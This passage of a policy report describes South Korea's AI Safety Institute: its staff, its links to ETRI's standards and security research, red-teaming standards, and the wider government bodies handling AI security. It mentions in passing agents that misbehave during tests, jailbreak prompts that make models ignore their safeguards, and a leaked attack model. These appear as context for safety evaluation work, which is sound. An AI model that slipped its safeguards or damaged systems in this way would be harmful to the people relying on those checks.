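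The institute has also asked the government for an isolated test facility, which was still only a request as of November 2026. The facility would have no connection to outside networks, so an agent that misbehaved during a test could not damage other systems. Korean companies would share its computers and evaluation tools. For the leakage tests with Singapore, the institutes kept most tools on local servers but used a real workspace on Slack, a messaging service. That was a reasonable compromise for office tasks, but it would be reckless in a test where the model is instructed to break into computers.

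### Plans for a larger role

Kim has suggested that South Korea could one day evaluate AI for the United States and China, which are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important systems. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), he calls the idea a hope for now and says the country would first need advanced AI and the ability to evaluate it. In August he had told the British officials who coordinate the international network that South Korea would take an active part in joint evaluations.

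Joint work is more realistic than third-party evaluation. A third-party evaluator would need the trust of both governments and access to models from both countries' developers, and Korea AISI has not yet tested even a Korean model before release.

The government intends to address many of these problems in a national master plan for AI safety, due in December 2026. A working group of about 25 people from government, industry and research, including the institute, began reviewing the draft in October. It has three strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to the risks of advanced AI, and a safer environment for the public in daily life (김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*). As announced, none of the strategies includes a commitment to give the institute access to unreleased models.

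## What has passed from ETRI's security research to the institute?

Public documents contain almost no evidence that security expertise reached Korea AISI from the rest of ETRI, whether through engineers transferring, evaluators adopting the security laboratories' methods, or joint projects. The institute's connection with ETRI's standards work is better documented.

### Where the staff came from

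The Korea AI Safety Institute does not name the heads of its three sections on its organisation chart. Other documents identify six staff members, including the director, and give some information about their backgrounds.

| Name | Work at Korea AISI | Field | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Myung-joo | Director | Information security, AI ethics | Seoul Women's University |
| Noh Jaewon | Safety evaluation | Wireless networks, then AI policy | Software Policy & Research Institute |
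| Cho Jiyeon | Not stated | AI policy | Software Policy & Research Institute |
| Shin Sungpil | Senior researcher | AI standards | ETRI |
| Lee Taewhi | Lead researcher on the safety framework | Large-scale data processing | Not stated |
| Kim Jaeyoon | Fundamental research | Attacks on AI models | Not stated |

Three of the six came from outside ETRI, and one came from ETRI's standards work. None is known to have come from an ETRI security division, an ETRI AI laboratory or NSR.

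According to the International Institute of Communications' *Sungpil Shin*, Shin had more than ten years' experience at ETRI and led work on an international roadmap for AI standards. SCAI's contributor profile *Taewhi LEE* (2025) does not mention Lee's earlier jobs. Lee may have worked elsewhere in ETRI, but large-scale data processing is not a security field.

Noh and Cho wrote *AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, a study of AI risks, with two colleagues while at the Software Policy & Research Institute, a Korean policy body. Noh has the closest link to ETRI's security research. While at Hanyang University, Noh published on securing public Wi-Fi and shared a patent for detecting fake access points, a problem that ETRI's Safe Wi-Fi engineers also worked on. Noh also worked there on a small study for ETRI in 2015 on security threats to connected transport. The link is loose, though, because Noh then spent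 more than two years on AI policy before joining the institute.

Six people are too few to settle the question. The institute had 14 staff in 2025, according to *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. If four of the 14 had come from security laboratories, a random sample of four people would include none of them about 21% of the time. The sample is also biased, because the four people whose previous employers are known all publish or appear in public, and an engineer used to classified work may do neither.

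Security is a small part of the institute's hiring criteria. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* lists eight kinds of skill and experience. Only one concerns attacks, and it mentions red teaming and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The others include AI ethics, benchmarks for language models, and methods for developing safety-critical software, such as that in nuclear systems. The list does not include cryptography or network defence, two of ETRI's older specialities.

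### Methods and standards

Much of the institute's approach to testing comes from abroad. It bases its list of nationally important risks on what it calls "global discussions". In its slides, the institute names Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as the tools for the international network's joint tests. According to Asia Economy, its first project at home was a system for managing AI risks, which it planned to develop with companies including LG, Naver and Kakao.

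The institute could still have used ETRI's methods in its own tests, but its published list of evaluations is too brief for outsiders to tell where the procedures came from.

A 2025 ETRI survey of attacks on language and vision models, and defences against them, combines AI and security research. In an adversarial attack, someone designs an input to make a model fail, for example by changing a picture slightly so that the model misidentifies it. ETRI lists the survey under Kim Jaeyoon, who works in the institute's own research section. The survey therefore shows that the institute does some AI security research, but not that it inherited any. The entry also names 김성엽, presumably the lead author, without giving a department. If 김성엽 belongs to one of ETRI's security groups, the survey would be the only known joint paper between those groups and the institute.

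ETRI also studied AI safety outside its security divisions. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024), from its technology policy division, compares Korean and foreign experts' views on how companies should reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. It covers practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities, containing models and pausing dangerous training. Testing for dangerous capabilities is now part of the institute's job, but the idea was common among AI safety researchers abroad, so ETRI need not have been the source.

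ETRI's biggest documented contribution to AI testing is an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which ISO and IEC adopted on 3 November 2025. Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher in ETRI's Intelligence & Information Standards Research Section, proposed it and edited it over about five years with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist.

The standard extends existing rules for software testing to AI. Unlike a conventional program's behaviour, an AI model's depends on the data it learned from as well as its code. The standard therefore adds one stage for testing the data, including its accuracy and completeness, and another for testing the trained model. Testers identify the main risks first and focus on them. They can check for unfair results and for drift, the loss of performance that can occur after a model goes into use. They can also use adversarial testing, the part of the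 standard closest to information security.

This work came mainly from outside security research, however. International committees on AI and software testing developed the standard together, and ETRI says it grew out of two Korean projects on evaluating AI in medical devices. A hospital needs to know whether a diagnostic system works equally well for different patients, even when nobody is attacking it.

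Jeon is also editing ISO/IEC 42119-7, a standard for red teaming. It will define common terms, procedures and methods for attacking an AI system to find security flaws and harmful or biased answers. Work began in March 2025 and is due to finish in December 2027, eighteen months after the science ministry signed the agreement with Anthropic under which the institute is to red-team AI agents. The institute could therefore at most start from a draft of the standard.

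A third standard in the series, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is closer to the institute's everyday work. It covers AI systems that respond to text prompts with text, such as chatbots, and gives guidance on evaluating their quality and safety, including through benchmarks. ETRI presents it as a follow-up to Jeon's first standard but names no proposer or editor, so this standard is weaker evidence of ETRI's influence than the other two.

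Shin could have brought this work into the institute, since he has contributed to SC 42, the international AI committee that helped develop Jeon's standard. It is unclear whether the institute's evaluators follow that standard. If they do, the credit belongs mainly to ETRI's standards section.

### Partners and joint work

Except possibly for the 2025 survey, no known paper, project or agreement links Korea AISI with NSR or one of ETRI's security divisions. 이 names Singapore's institute, the Telecommunications Technology Association, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as partners. Google DeepMind signed an agreement with the science ministry in April 2026, and the institute is discussing safety frameworks and testing methods with the company on that basis.

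The institute also launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and other bodies on its opening day. The Korea Times (2024) named only some of the members, including Naver, KT, Kakao, Seoul National University and Korea University, so a security laboratory could be among the rest.

The institute also looks outside ETRI for expertise. For national security, it has worked with IST, an American think tank that brings together AI developers, policymakers and national security professionals. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) describes their collaboration on AI risk. Kim also plans to hand some tests to specialist private companies.

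The lack of a published agreement is only weak evidence that ETRI's own security divisions have not helped the institute, because one part of ETRI can presumably help another without signing anything. NSR is a separate institution and would be more likely to need an agreement, but it guards state secrets and may not publish one. For the ETRI divisions, the lack of joint papers is somewhat stronger evidence, because ETRI lists its researchers' publications online.

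The institute's strongest documented link with the security services is a plan by the National Intelligence Service (NIS) to work with Korea AISI on a threat database and a safety evaluation system. These would cover cyberattacks, national security, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to 방 (2026), in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*.

The NIS presented its plans in September 2026 at a cybersecurity conference it co-hosted with NSR. NSR may well help carry them out, but 방 mentions it only as co-host. The NIS and the institute could also learn from each other, since the NIS knows more about hostile states and the institute has experience testing commercial models.

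### Who else handles AI security

The NIS has a much broader security role than Korea AISI. In March 2025, the government put the Office of National Security in overall charge of handling national security threats from AI and made the NIS the lead coordinating agency. The NIS had opened its own National AI Security Center in February. In August, it briefed about 800 information security officials on using AI safely, according to MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025).

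The NIS's more recent work overlaps with the institute's. In the first half of 2026 it examined how about 290 public bodies were using AI and managing its security, and it has been red-teaming the systems of 17 that asked for a check. It plans to issue a red-teaming guide in December 2026 and open a test facility for public bodies and ethical hackers in 2027. It also wants to extend its safety evaluations from language models to agents. A playbook due in December will set out compulsory security measures for public bodies, while Korea AISI can only supply evidence for others to act on.

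The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) works on the security of ordinary computer systems, which attackers can now target with AI. It counted 2,383 intrusions in 2025, up from 1,887 the year before, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026). In June 2026 KISA, the NIS and the science ministry published a plan for securing the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that programs depend on. Under the plan, friendly hackers may look for flaws at any time and report them if they follow the organisation's rules. The NIS and the ministry are running a trial with eight public bodies and seven companies.

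The National AI Strategy Committee, which sets policy across the government, announced in September 2026 that security would become a basic principle at every stage of AI, from developing a model to running it. Its special committee on security is to draw up a Korean cybersecurity framework for AI that is compatible with other countries' systems, as 박 (2026) reported in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*. Jeon is a member of the Strategy Committee, which gives ETRI's standards work another route into national policy. Korea AISI also has a policy role, and its *AI Safety Policy* mentions the institute's work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee.

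The science ministry has also kept some of the work. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the government plans a joint response system with the private sector, which would centrally manage information about AI vulnerabilities and software fixes. The ministry, not the institute, joined OpenAI's access programme for governments and gained access to the company's latest models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. This could help the institute if the ministry shares its access.

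In September 2026 the ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud over one led by SK Telecom to build an AI model for cybersecurity. *네이버클라우드, 보안 AI 최종 사업자…이달 개발 착수* (박, 2026) lists security companies, several LG businesses, the Financial Security Institute and future users such as Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power as members. It does not name ETRI, NSR or Korea AISI, but it leaves some universities and research institutes unnamed. The government is lending the consortium 256 advanced Nvidia chips for ten months, subject to a review halfway through.

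The consortium has 33 members and plans separate models for attack and defence. It wants to give South Korean security companies a shared tool, because their foreign competitors have better access to the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, also reports calls to compare the Korean models with commercial ones under the same conditions, on tasks such as finding real flaws without raising false alarms.

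Korea AISI does a small share of the country's AI security work. It doesn't defend networks, respond to break-ins or set compulsory rules for public bodies. The AI Basic Act also excludes AI used for national defence and security. In a 2025 analysis for CSIS, Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim doubted that an institute with 14 staff and so many duties could study defence and security risks in depth, and suggested a separate body for national security threats. The NIS centre already does part of that job, at least for public bodies.

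English-language reports can make the institute's security role look larger than it is. Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026) describes the institute's June agreement as a security partnership, but Korean reports use the Korean word for "safety".

But the institute tests general-purpose models that the public and companies use, and its work covers cyber risks, national security and the behaviour of agents, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. The NIS instead concentrates on systems in public bodies, although its planned evaluations could narrow this difference. The Naver Cloud consortium's attack model would be an obvious candidate for the institute to test, since a model built to find and exploit flaws could do serious harm if it leaked. Neither of 박's articles on the project mentions such a test.
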